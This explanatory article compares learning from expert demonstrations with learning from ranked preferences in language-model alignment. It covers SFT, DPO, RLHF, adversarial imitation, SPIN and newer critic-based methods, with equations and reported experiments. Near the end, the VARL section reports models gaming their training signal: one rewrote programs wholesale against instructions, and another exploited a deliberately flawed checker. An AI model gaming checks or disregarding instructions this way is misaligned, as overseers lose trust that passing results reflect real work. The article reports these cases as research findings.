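# Learning from Expert Demonstrations versus Ranked Preferences in Language Model Alignment

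## What do expert demonstrations and ranked preferences each tell a model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a collection of documents, which for Meta's Llama 3 contained more than 15 trillion tokens. The trained model writes fluently, but predicting web pages is a different aim from answering questions helpfully and truthfully. Alignment is further training meant to teach the model to do the latter.

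Alignment training needs some record of what people want, and developers generally use two kinds. The first is a demonstration, in which an expert (a person or a stronger model) writes the response a good assistant should give. The second is a preference, in which the model writes several responses, called generated samples, and someone judges which is better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used both to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts, then ranked the model's outputs on 33,000. Labelers liked the model better after it was trained on the demonstrations, and better still after it was trained on the rankings.

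Suppose a user asks why the moon looks bigger near the horizon. The expert answer, E, explains that this is an illusion, that the moon covers almost exactly the same angle of sky at the horizon as overhead (which can be checked with a pea held at arm's length), and that psychologists still dispute the cause. The model's own good sample, A, also calls it an illusion, but presents one disputed explanation, that we compare the moon with nearby trees and buildings, as settled. The model's poor sample, B, falsely claims that the air near the horizon magnifies the moon like a lens.

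### The probability of a whole response

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the prompt and everything written so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $m$ tokens,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

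Products of this kind shrink quickly as answers get longer. Suppose E has 50 tokens and B has 15, and the model gives each token a probability of 0.8. Then B has a likelihood of about one in 28 and E of about one in 70,000. This difference comes only from length and doesn't depend on which answer is right.

The likelihood of E is therefore a poor measure of how often users get an answer like E. E is one exact string, while the chance of an answer like it is the sum of the probabilities of every wording that makes the same points, and there may be millions. Training could make E ten times likelier, raising its probability to one in 7,000, and a user would still almost never see it. Whether users saw more answers like E would depend on how training changed the probabilities of the other wordings. Those probabilities often rise and fall with E's because the same parameters produce all of them,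 but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

There is a second gap between likelihood and sampling. Each factor in the product is conditioned on E's own earlier words, so a model can become very good at finishing E once someone else has begun it, while rarely beginning that way itself. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) describes the general form of this problem as distributional shift, because the model is trained on the expert's partial sentences but must continue from its own in use.

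### What a demonstration contains

The record of a demonstration is a prompt and E. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the plainest way to use it. Training raises the probability of each token of E in turn, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\log \pi(E \mid x) = -\sum_{j} \log \pi(E_j \mid x, E_1, \dots, E_{j-1}),$$

averaged over all the demonstrations. Neither A nor B occurs in this expression. Probabilities must sum to one, so whatever E gains some other strings lose, but the loss comes out the same whether the gain is at the expense of B, of A or of gibberish.

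When its loss is averaged over everything the expert might write, SFT has the same solution as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the expert's distribution of responses to the model's. This divergence is the log of the ratio of the expert's probability for a response to the model's, averaged over the expert's responses. It is therefore large when the model gives almost no probability to something the expert writes. Sun and van der Schaar link this to SFT's tendency to spread probability over everything in the demonstrations instead of concentrating it on the best of them.

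A demonstration can support a stronger reading. Zeng and colleagues treat it as a choice from the set of all possible responses, so an expert who writes E has implicitly passed over A, B and everything else. Self-play fine-tuning applies this reading by training a model to favour demonstrations over its own samples. But even the stronger reading doesn't rank A against B, because the expert chose neither. A model might come to favour A over B because A resembles E more (both call the effect an illusion), but it would be generalising from E, without any expert judgement comparing A and B.

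### What a ranking contains

A ranked preference consists of a prompt, two responses, A and B, and a judgment that A is better. It doesn't require an expert to have written a response. The judgment doesn't include how much better A is, so it would be the same whether A was excellent and B dangerous or the two differed only by a comma.

To get from verdicts to something trainable, most methods assume that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that the chance of a judge preferring A depends only on the difference in rewards. This is the Bradley–Terry model:

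$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the two responses have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be chosen. If A's reward is higher by 2, A has an 88% chance. Repeated judgments of the same pair can therefore show the size of the difference, while a single judgment indicates only which reward is higher. For example, if a hundred judges compare the same pair and 88 choose A, the estimated difference is about 2.

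In classical reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to the verdicts and then train the language model to earn high reward while staying close to a frozen copy of itself, the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as SFT left it. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

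The second term is the KL penalty, this time averaged over the trained model's own samples, and the constant $\beta$ sets its strength. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used such a penalty to stop the model from moving too far from the original. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and because without it the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

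### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. Solving that for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

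Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over all possible responses. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log [\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, which is positive for a response that has become likelier than it was under the reference model and negative for one that has become less likely. The implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the unpreferred one is the margin. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises

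$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response (A in the example) and $y_l$ the unpreferred one (B). Its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest and against which training steps, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

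The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and the expectation is an average over the pairs in the data. Inside the last bracket, the first term is the change in parameters that would most increase the log-likelihood of A, and the second term lowers the log-likelihood of B. The $\sigma$ in front is a weighting factor between 0 and 1. It is large when the implicit rewards rank B above A and small once A is well ahead. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this factor can cause the model to degenerate. The constant $\beta$ scales the step. It is also part of the implicit rewards, so a larger $\beta$ makes the weight fall after a smaller change in probabilities. E has no term of its own in the gradient, so any change in its probability while the model trains on this pair is a side effect.

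For a single pair, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$ at margin $m$ and the weighting factor is $1/(1+e^{m})$:

| Margin | Bradley–Terry chance that A wins | Loss | Weighting factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

When training starts from the reference model, every pair begins at a margin of 0. At a margin of 5, the factor is about a seventy-fifth of its initial value, so the pair has almost no effect on training, though the factor never reaches zero.

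These margins correspond to very large changes in the likelihood of whole strings but rather small changes per token. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 2 means that the odds of A against B have grown by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, relative to the reference model. If A and B were each 100 tokens long, making every token of A about 10% more likely and every token of B about 10% less likely would produce this change.

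Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case that shows how much a ranking can leave undetermined. A reference model gives two answers a probability of one half each and a third answer zero, and the only data is a single preference for the first over the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer has probability zero and the first has any probability above zero, so the rest can go to the third answer, which the data doesn't cover. The RLHF objective rules this out because its KL penalty forbids putting probability where the reference model has none. The case is extreme, since real training starts at the reference model and stops long before any probability reaches zero, but the loss would be the same whether the third answer was E or nonsense.

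### The usual case for each

Most of the argument for preferences is about cost. Rafailov and colleagues write that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, and Zeng and colleagues write that demonstrations are typically more expensive. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, report that producing mathematics data with OpenAI's GPT-4o cost them 0.23 cents per demonstration and 0.11 cents per preference, a ratio of roughly two to one. For human work, they use published figures of 50 cents to a dollar per demonstration and 67 cents per preference, and estimate a ratio between two to one and one to one. The published figures themselves give ratios from 1.5 to one down to about 0.75 to one, so human preferences seem to save less money than is generally believed. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation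 Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, also call demonstrations typically more expensive, but they cite Raghavendra and colleagues for this rather than a separate measurement.

Annotation is the main expense for both demonstrations and preferences. Wang and colleagues put the computing cost of training at no more than 0.03 cents per example for models of up to 8 billion parameters. The best way to divide the budget is less clear. Across four tasks, Raghavendra and colleagues found that SFT alone worked best below about 1,000 examples, and that the best share of preference data grew with larger budgets. Wang and colleagues found that on most tasks, between 55% and 75% of the range of possible splits came within 10% of the best result, so the exact split often mattered little. Both studies measured overall performance on each task, not whether a model can tell a good response from a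 slightly better one.

Preferences have running costs too. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes companies employing full-time teams to compare outputs, and says the expense limits scale. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) notes that pairs of responses are easy to generate, but human verdicts on them are slow and expensive. Sun and van der Schaar add that preference learning works best when annotators keep judging fresh samples as the model changes, which can cost too much to be practical. Unlike an expert demonstration, a verdict on two responses matters less once the model stops writing anything like one of them.

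Ranked preferences are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. If labelers judged independently and all pairs were equally hard, the lower figure would mean that each picked the better response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of only about 1.6. Given a single verdict per pair, DPO still lowers its loss by widening that difference to 5 and beyond. Sun and van der Schaar attribute the noise to having one model write both responses, which leaves judges uncertain. The noise matters most for fine distinctions, where judges are most likely to disagree.

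Sun and van der Schaar also claim that demonstrations are always higher quality and less noisy, which seems too strong because it depends on the experts. The comparison also favors demonstrations, because two experts would answer the moon question in different words and nobody would count the difference as an error.

Zeng and colleagues also object to preference data on the grounds of privacy and the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions. Bradley–Terry assumes that each answer has a single hidden score, which can fail even when every judge is consistent. In their example, three people each hold a coherent ranking of three answers, yet two out of three prefer the first to the second, two out of three the second to the third, and two out of three the third to the first. No set of rewards reproduces these majorities. Privacy is a problem when, for example, a hospital may be unable to send patient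 records to outside annotators, but it can use the diagnoses its own doctors have already written as demonstrations. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) also starts from the difficulty of collecting good preference data, and its method learns a reward from demonstrations alone.

One argument against demonstrations is that a model that only imitates a fixed set of expert answers has no evident way to surpass them. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, argue that offline imitation in general has this problem, because the learner cannot try anything outside the data and so struggles to improve on what the expert did. Zeng and colleagues argue in favor of preferences that a reward model combined with reinforcement learning can lead a language model to good responses that no demonstration contains.

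Preferences also limit what a model can learn, though in a different way. A judge can only choose among the responses on offer, so if the model never writes anything as good as E, comparing its samples will not reveal E. Comparisons also seem poor at teaching a model a new way of answering. Raghavendra and colleagues ran DPO directly on a Llama model that had seen no demonstrations. Before training, it often answered mathematics problems with just a word or phrase, and 10,000 preference pairs neither taught it the required step-by-step format nor meaningfully improved its scores. Using a tenth of the same budget for demonstrations first fixed the format and raised the scores substantially.

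## How does adversarial training on demonstrations work?

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, adversarial alignment from demonstrations uses the model's own responses. Developers sample responses from the model, compare them with the expert's answers to the same prompts, and train the model until the two are hard to tell apart. Nobody judges the samples, because how training treats a response depends only on whether the expert or the model wrote it. In the moon example, E counts as preferred and both A and B count as unpreferred, although A is a good answer.

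### Generative adversarial imitation learning

The idea is older than today's chatbots. In 2016 Ho and Ermon published generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a way to train an agent to act like an expert when nobody can write down a reward for the task. It uses two networks. For text, the first is the language model $\pi$. The second is a discriminator, a classifier whose output $D(x,y)$ estimates the probability that the expert wrote response $y$ to prompt $x$. Zeng and colleagues give the objective of TextGAIL, a version for language models. With $\pi_E$ for the expert's distribution of responses, it amounts to

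$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\big[\log D(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[\log(1-D(x,y')) + \lambda\log\pi(y'\mid x)\big].$$

(They label the two classes the other way round, so their $D$ is $1-D$ here.)

Each discriminator update moves the discriminator's output towards 1 on demonstrations and towards 0 on generated samples. Each model update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The last term penalizes putting all the probability on a few responses, since $\log\pi$ is highest in that case.

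The gradient of $D$ cannot pass directly back into the language model because sampling a discrete token is not differentiable. Developers therefore use the discriminator's score as a reward, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of higher-scoring samples, much as in RLHF. This changes the model's outputs and leaves the discriminator out of date, so developers have to keep updating both.

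### Two directions of the KL divergence

Sun and van der Schaar show that SFT and this kind of adversarial training both shrink a KL divergence between the expert and the model, but in opposite directions. SFT minimises the forward divergence, which averages over the expert's responses. The reverse divergence averages over the model's own:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_E(y\mid x)\big].$$

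Both are zero when the model matches the expert exactly, so the choice between them matters only when the model can't do that, which is usually the case. Suppose an expert answers the moon question with a short correct answer about half the time and a long correct answer about half the time, and makes the magnifying-air mistake one time in a hundred. Suppose training can reach only two models, one that spreads its probability evenly and one that nearly always gives the short answer.

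| | Short, correct | Long, correct | Wrong | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | | |
| Spread-out model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Concentrated model | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The forward divergence favours the spread-out model, even though a third of its answers are wrong, because the concentrated model almost never gives the long answer that the expert often gives. The reverse divergence heavily penalises answers the expert rarely writes and only lightly penalises leaving out answers the expert does write, so it favours the concentrated model. Researchers call the first behaviour mass-covering and the second mode-seeking. Mode-seeking sounds better for a chatbot, since a user sees one answer and wants it to be right, but it reduces variety.

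Sun and van der Schaar offer some evidence that mass-covering hurts SFT when good answers vary a lot. They used demonstrations from GPT-4 to fine-tune GPT-2 for harmlessness and Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma for helpfulness, then scored both with public reward models. SFT scored higher than GPT-4 on harmlessness, where few kinds of response are acceptable, but lower on helpfulness. However, the two tasks used different models, and GPT-4 had refused some of the harmful test prompts, so the variety of good answers may not fully explain the difference.

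### The reward a discriminator yields

The reverse divergence is hard to minimise because its formula includes $\pi_E(y\mid x)$, the probability that the expert would write a response the model has just produced. The demonstrations are samples from the expert and don't include these probabilities, and a human expert couldn't supply them.

A discriminator gets round this. For a given response, the best possible classifier outputs

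$$D^*(x,y) = \frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_E(y\mid x)+\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

If a response turns up three times as often among demonstrations as among generated samples, for instance, the best estimate that the expert wrote it is 75%. Rearranging gives

$$\log D^* - \log(1-D^*) = \log\pi_E(y\mid x) - \log\pi(y\mid x),$$

which is the quantity inside the reverse divergence with its sign flipped. So if developers use $r = \log D - \log(1-D)$ as the reward, raising its average over the model's samples lowers the reverse divergence, and neither probability has to be known separately. The reward is also easy to read off. Most classifiers compute a single unbounded number, the logit, and then squash it into a probability with $\sigma$. The reward is that number before squashing.

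This reward measures how much less often the model gives a response than the expert does, not how good the response is. If the expert gives an answer 10% of the time and the model gives it 20% of the time, its reward is $\log 0.5$, or about −0.7. Another answer, which the expert gives 1% of the time and the model 0.1%, has a reward of about +2.3. The first answer may well be better despite its lower reward, and the expert gives it more often. The reward only indicates whether training should raise or lower each response's probability, and it is zero for every response once the model matches the expert.

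All of this assumes a perfect discriminator. A real one can separate the two sources by any feature that differs between them, such as formatting. Sun and van der Schaar also call adversarial training unstable and compute-intensive, a particular concern with large language models. Their own method trains a discriminator once on fixed sets of text, so its results depend heavily on which texts are contrasted.

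### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, got rid of the separate discriminator. Their method, SPIN, starts from a model that has already had SFT and reuses the same demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

1. For every prompt, sample a response $y'$ from the current model $\pi_t$.
2. Pair it with the demonstration $y$ for that prompt, with the demonstration as the preferred response.
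3. Starting from $\pi_t$, train a new model $\pi$ to minimise the loss below.
4. Put the new model in the place of $\pi_t$ and begin again.

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right],\qquad \ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$$

This is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ written for $\beta$ and the last round's model as the reference model.

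Chen and colleagues show how a language model can act as its own discriminator, starting from a game between two players. The main player is a function $f$ that should score demonstrations above generated samples. The opponent is the next language model, which should write responses that $f$ scores highly, with a KL penalty for moving away from the current model $\pi_t$. The opponent's problem has the same kind of exact solution as the RLHF objective, $\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t\, e^{f/\lambda}$. They then restrict $f$ to the form $\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_t)$, where $\pi$ is a language model, which makes the solution $\pi$ itself. Training the discriminator therefore also produces the next language model, so no reinforcement learning is needed.

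The logistic loss $\ell$ keeps the scores from becoming too extreme, as it does in DPO. If training maximised the plain difference $f(y)-f(y')$, it could increase this difference indefinitely by pushing the generated sample's score towards minus infinity.

Because $\pi_t$ is both the starting point and the reference, every margin returns to zero at the start of a round. A demonstration that had almost stopped affecting training by the end of one round therefore affects it again in the next, when it is paired with a fresh sample. The pair of E and A also starts with the same weight as the pair of E and B, so training at first pushes down the good sample as hard as the false one.

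The paper illustrates the effect with a question about how commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration includes a disclaimer about lacking current data and names buses as historically the most popular option. The SFT model gives precise percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking, which were probably made up. After one round of adversarial training, the model's answer also includes a disclaimer about current figures and describes public transport in general terms. That is a real improvement, though the demonstration and the SFT model's answer differed widely to begin with.

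### What the theorems guarantee

Chen and colleagues prove two results about SPIN. Theorem 5.2 concerns where the process stops. It assumes that the loss $\ell$ is convex and never increasing, that its slope at zero is negative, and that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the demonstrations' distribution exactly. Then:

- If $\pi_t$ already matches that distribution, it is a global minimum of the loss for every $\lambda \ge 0$.
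- If $\pi_t$ doesn't match, there is some $\lambda$ for which it is not a global minimum.

The first half holds because the margins of any candidate model average to zero when demonstrations and samples come from the same distribution. A convex loss averaged over these margins can't fall below its value at the average margin, $\ell(0)$, and leaving the model unchanged achieves that value. The second half guarantees only that a suitable $\lambda$ exists, and a developer's chosen value may not be suitable. It also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the better model.

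Theorem 5.4 describes a single round with the logistic loss. It assumes that training reaches the global minimum and that a language model can represent the answer, which is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, one perfect round makes the model match the expert's distribution. At $\lambda = 2$, it moves the model part of the way. For example, if the expert writes a response four times as often as the model does, that response's probability doubles before all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. With $\lambda$ below 1, the round overshoots the expert's distribution.

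Taking logarithms of this formula shows that, after a perfect round, the implicit reward of a response equals $\log(\pi_E/\pi_t)$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Apart from that constant, this is the discriminator's reward. SPIN therefore estimates the same quantity as adversarial training with two networks. In both methods, the reward measures how much the model underproduces a response relative to the expert, rather than the quality of the response, and the signal fades as the samples come to resemble the demonstrations.

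Both theorems also average over everything the expert might write, but a typical data set has only one demonstration per prompt, which gives very little information about the expert's other answers to that prompt.

### How SPIN differs from DPO

SPIN's loss closely matches DPO's, and the two are nearly the same in code, but their preference labels come from different sources. DPO uses labels from judges who compared the responses, while SPIN always treats the demonstration as the better response. If the model writes something better than the demonstration, SPIN still trains it to write that less often.

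Chen and colleagues add that DPO can run once on a fixed set of pairs, whereas SPIN needs new samples every round. SPIN also works with other convex, decreasing losses that don't resemble DPO's. They suggest using SPIN between SFT and preference training, and acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations limits the performance it can reach.

### SPIN's results

The main experiment, from 2024, used zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on about 200,000 dialogues. Chen and colleagues took 50,000 of the prompts and ran four rounds of SPIN. From the second round on, they trained on the previous round's samples as well as the new ones. The model's average score rose from 58.14 to 63.16 on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which then covered six benchmarks of commonsense reasoning, general knowledge, truthfulness and school mathematics.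 The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two together about one. By comparison, two further passes of ordinary SFT over the full data added less than one point.

The comparison model was zephyr-7b-beta, which Hugging Face had trained from the same starting model with DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs judged by GPT-4. SPIN's average score was about the same as zephyr's after one round and higher after two. On these benchmarks, demonstrations the model had already seen helped as much as a new set of preferences. But the benchmarks mostly test whether an answer is correct, not which of two acceptable answers a person would prefer, which is what preference data are for.

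The demonstrations in the SPIN experiment came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's Turbo APIs. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe them as human-annotated and present SPIN as a way to improve without a stronger model's help. Because the "human" player in the game was a stronger language model, the experiment shows a 7-billion-parameter model moving closer to a better one. It doesn't show whether SPIN gains as much from answers that people wrote.

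The size of the gain is also uncertain. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, reran SPIN on the same model and the same kind of data, and measured scores of 59.48 before training, 60.32 after one round and 61.02 after two. Their first round gained 0.84 points, whereas Chen and colleagues' gained 2.66. The starting scores also differ, so how each group ran the benchmarks probably explains part of the discrepancy. Both groups found an improvement, but Li, Li and colleagues' is small enough that a few points on one benchmark could account for much of it.

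### Learning a reward and a model together

Li and colleagues reached nearly the same algorithm from another direction. They asked why developers learn a reward from preferences but not from demonstrations, and set up a problem with two levels:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

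The lower level is the RLHF objective and the upper level is the SFT objective. Training chooses the reward $r_\theta$ so that the best model under that reward would be likely to generate the demonstrations. As in inverse reinforcement learning, the aim is to find a reward that would explain why the expert wrote what they did.

A small example shows how the solution can differ from SFT's. A reference model gives three responses a probability of one third each, and only the third appears as a demonstration. SFT moves all the probability to that response. If the reward can only range from 0 to $R$, the two-level problem gives the third response a probability of $e^{R/\beta}/(2+e^{R/\beta})$. At $R/\beta = 2$ that is 79%, with about 11% for each of the others. Li and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a pretrained model's other behaviors may be worth keeping. The other responses keep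 some probability only because the reward is capped, and without a cap the solution would approach SFT's.

Solving one optimisation inside another is costly, but the problem can be rewritten as a contest that needs no nesting:

$$\max_{\theta}\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E,\;\tilde y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{r_\theta(x,y) - r_\theta(x,\tilde y)}{\beta}\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

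Training raises the reward on demonstrations and lowers it on generated samples $\tilde y$, while the model moves towards outputs that the current reward scores highly. Generated samples serve as bad examples because the reward has to make the demonstrations likelier than everything else the model might write, although the original problem did not mention them in that role.

Li and colleagues derive two algorithms from this. One trains an explicit reward model and costs about as much as RLHF. In theory it alternates between reward and language model, but in their experiments they trained the reward once over all the data and then the language model once. The other algorithm, called IRFT, replaces the reward with the implicit reward and updates the language model directly, using the gradient

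$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)\big].$$

SPIN is the special case of IRFT that draws new samples only once per round.

If the samples $\tilde y$ come fresh from the model in training, the second term of this gradient averages to zero, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one. Only the SFT gradient remains, so the first step of every SPIN round is, on average, a plain SFT step. Apart from sampling noise, SPIN can differ from SFT only in later steps, when the model has changed since generating the samples and the logistic loss gives some pairs more weight than others.

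That may be why drawing samples more often didn't clearly help. On the zephyr model, Li and colleagues' best schedule, with ten generations, averaged 61.03, against 61.02 for two rounds of SPIN. The other schedules scored between 59.85 and 60.71. On the smaller pythia-1.4b, the best result was 37.69, compared with 37.27 after SFT. They recommend about five generations over the data, but these differences are too small to establish how many work best.

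They also tested more directly whether the models could tell good responses from worse ones. They took a public set of ranked pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness and used only the preferred responses as demonstrations. On held-out pairs, the SFT model gave the rejected responses a higher log-probability on average than the preferred ones. Both new algorithms favoured the preferred responses, though neither was trained on rejected responses. So contrasting demonstrations with generated samples seems to teach something about ranking that imitation alone doesn't. It is hard to say how much, because an average gap can hide many wrongly ordered pairs and differences in response length can shift it.

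### A critic that compares answers

Since 2025, several methods have brought back the separate discriminator, often to train reasoning models. These models write out intermediate steps before answering, but most expert data contain only the answer. The usual SFT objective would then require summing the likelihood of an answer over every chain of steps that could lead to it, which is infeasible. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) avoids this sum by scoring only the finished answer and using reinforcement learning to train the steps.

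RARO at first used a GAIL-style critic that saw one answer and classified it as the expert's or the model's. Training became unstable as the model improved, because the critic had nothing to compare the answer with and ended up guessing. In the final version, the critic receives a question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the model. It writes out its reasoning, then either picks the answer it identifies as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 if it picks the expert's answer, and the model gets 1 if the critic picks the model's. A tie gives each a fixed partial reward.

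When the two answers are equally good, a critic that guesses will be right half the time and earn 0.5 on average. With a tie reward of 0.55, one of the values Cai and colleagues tried, the critic does better to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure of its choice. The model then receives a steady reward for matching the expert, instead of one that depends on the critic's guess.

A single language model plays both roles, and training mixes in old answers so that the critic can still detect earlier mistakes. Cai and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2.5 models on Countdown (combining four integers to make 24), DeepMath (a collection of harder mathematics problems), and poetry, where GPT-5 compared each poem with the expert's.

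| Method | Countdown accuracy, 1.5B model | DeepMath accuracy, 7B model | Poetry win rate against the expert, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Iterative DPO, demonstration preferred | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

Iterative DPO resembles SPIN. It started from the SFT model and ran for three rounds, each using one new sample per question as the unpreferred response. In the table it never beats SFT, although it did beat SFT on poetry with a 3-billion-parameter model (6.6% against 2.3%). RARO scores well above both Iterative DPO and SFT. Some of that lead must come from reasoning rather than from the critic itself, because RARO's models learned to try a combination, check it and backtrack, and the SFT model did not.

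Cai and colleagues also used the trained critic to choose among the model's own answers. They sampled 16 answers per question and ran a knockout tournament in which the critic picked the winner of each match. This raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 53.6%. So a critic trained only to recognise the expert could usefully rank generated answers, at least in mathematics, where resembling the expert's answer is nearly the same as being correct.

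*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relaxes the rule that every generated sample is a negative example. It trains a discriminator on whole chains of reasoning and treats a model's chain as a positive example, alongside the demonstrations, when it reaches the same answer as the expert's.

### A discriminator alongside a correctness check

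For some tasks, a program can check the answer, for example by running code against tests. Reinforcement learning with such checks raises accuracy but rewards only what the program measures. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations to cover the rest. Its method, VARL, multiplies the check's result by the discriminator's probability $D$, so the reward is $D$ if the response passes and zero if it fails.

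The logit reward of Sun and van der Schaar cannot be used when rewards are multiplied, because it is negative for any response that looks more like the model's work than the expert's. A correct but unusual answer could score −2 while a wrong one scored 0, so training would push the model towards wrong answers. The logit reward is also unbounded, which can make training erratic. $D$ always lies between 0 and 1. With a perfect discriminator, its average over the model's samples is highest, at exactly one half, when the model matches the expert, so using $D$ still pulls the model towards the demonstrations. Training on $D$ reduces a different measure of distance, the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, instead of the reverse KL.

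Damani and colleagues also reduced each response to the features that matter for the task before showing it to the discriminator, which might otherwise separate the two sources by wordiness or formatting. For stories, they had another model write a compressed description. For code, they only removed the reasoning before the final program.

Their bug-fixing experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 22,000 faulty Python programs with human repairs. VARL raised the share of programs fixed from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as the human ones. Training on the tests alone reached similar accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch despite instructions not to. In a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker, training on the checker alone led the model to exploit the flaw, while VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. For stories, VARL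 raised the win rate against human writers from 2% to 22%. The check there was another language model's judgment of whether the generated story was better than the human one, so that experiment combined demonstrations with a kind of preference.

Damani and colleagues also trained the bug-fixing model on the discriminator's reward alone. The edits became small and human-like, but accuracy did not improve. They point out that if the discriminator had learned to recognise correct repairs, its reward would have worked as a checker. RARO's critic did raise accuracy without a checker, so adversarial training can teach more than style. VARL's discriminator is a classifier that scores one program at a time, while RARO's writes out its reasoning and is given the expert's answer for comparison. Cai and colleagues' ablations suggest that this difference is what matters. On DeepMath with the 1.5-billion-parameter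 model, full RARO reached 41.3%. Accuracy was 35.9% without the critic's reasoning and 36.9% with a critic given one answer at a time, both close to the 35.7% that SFT achieved.

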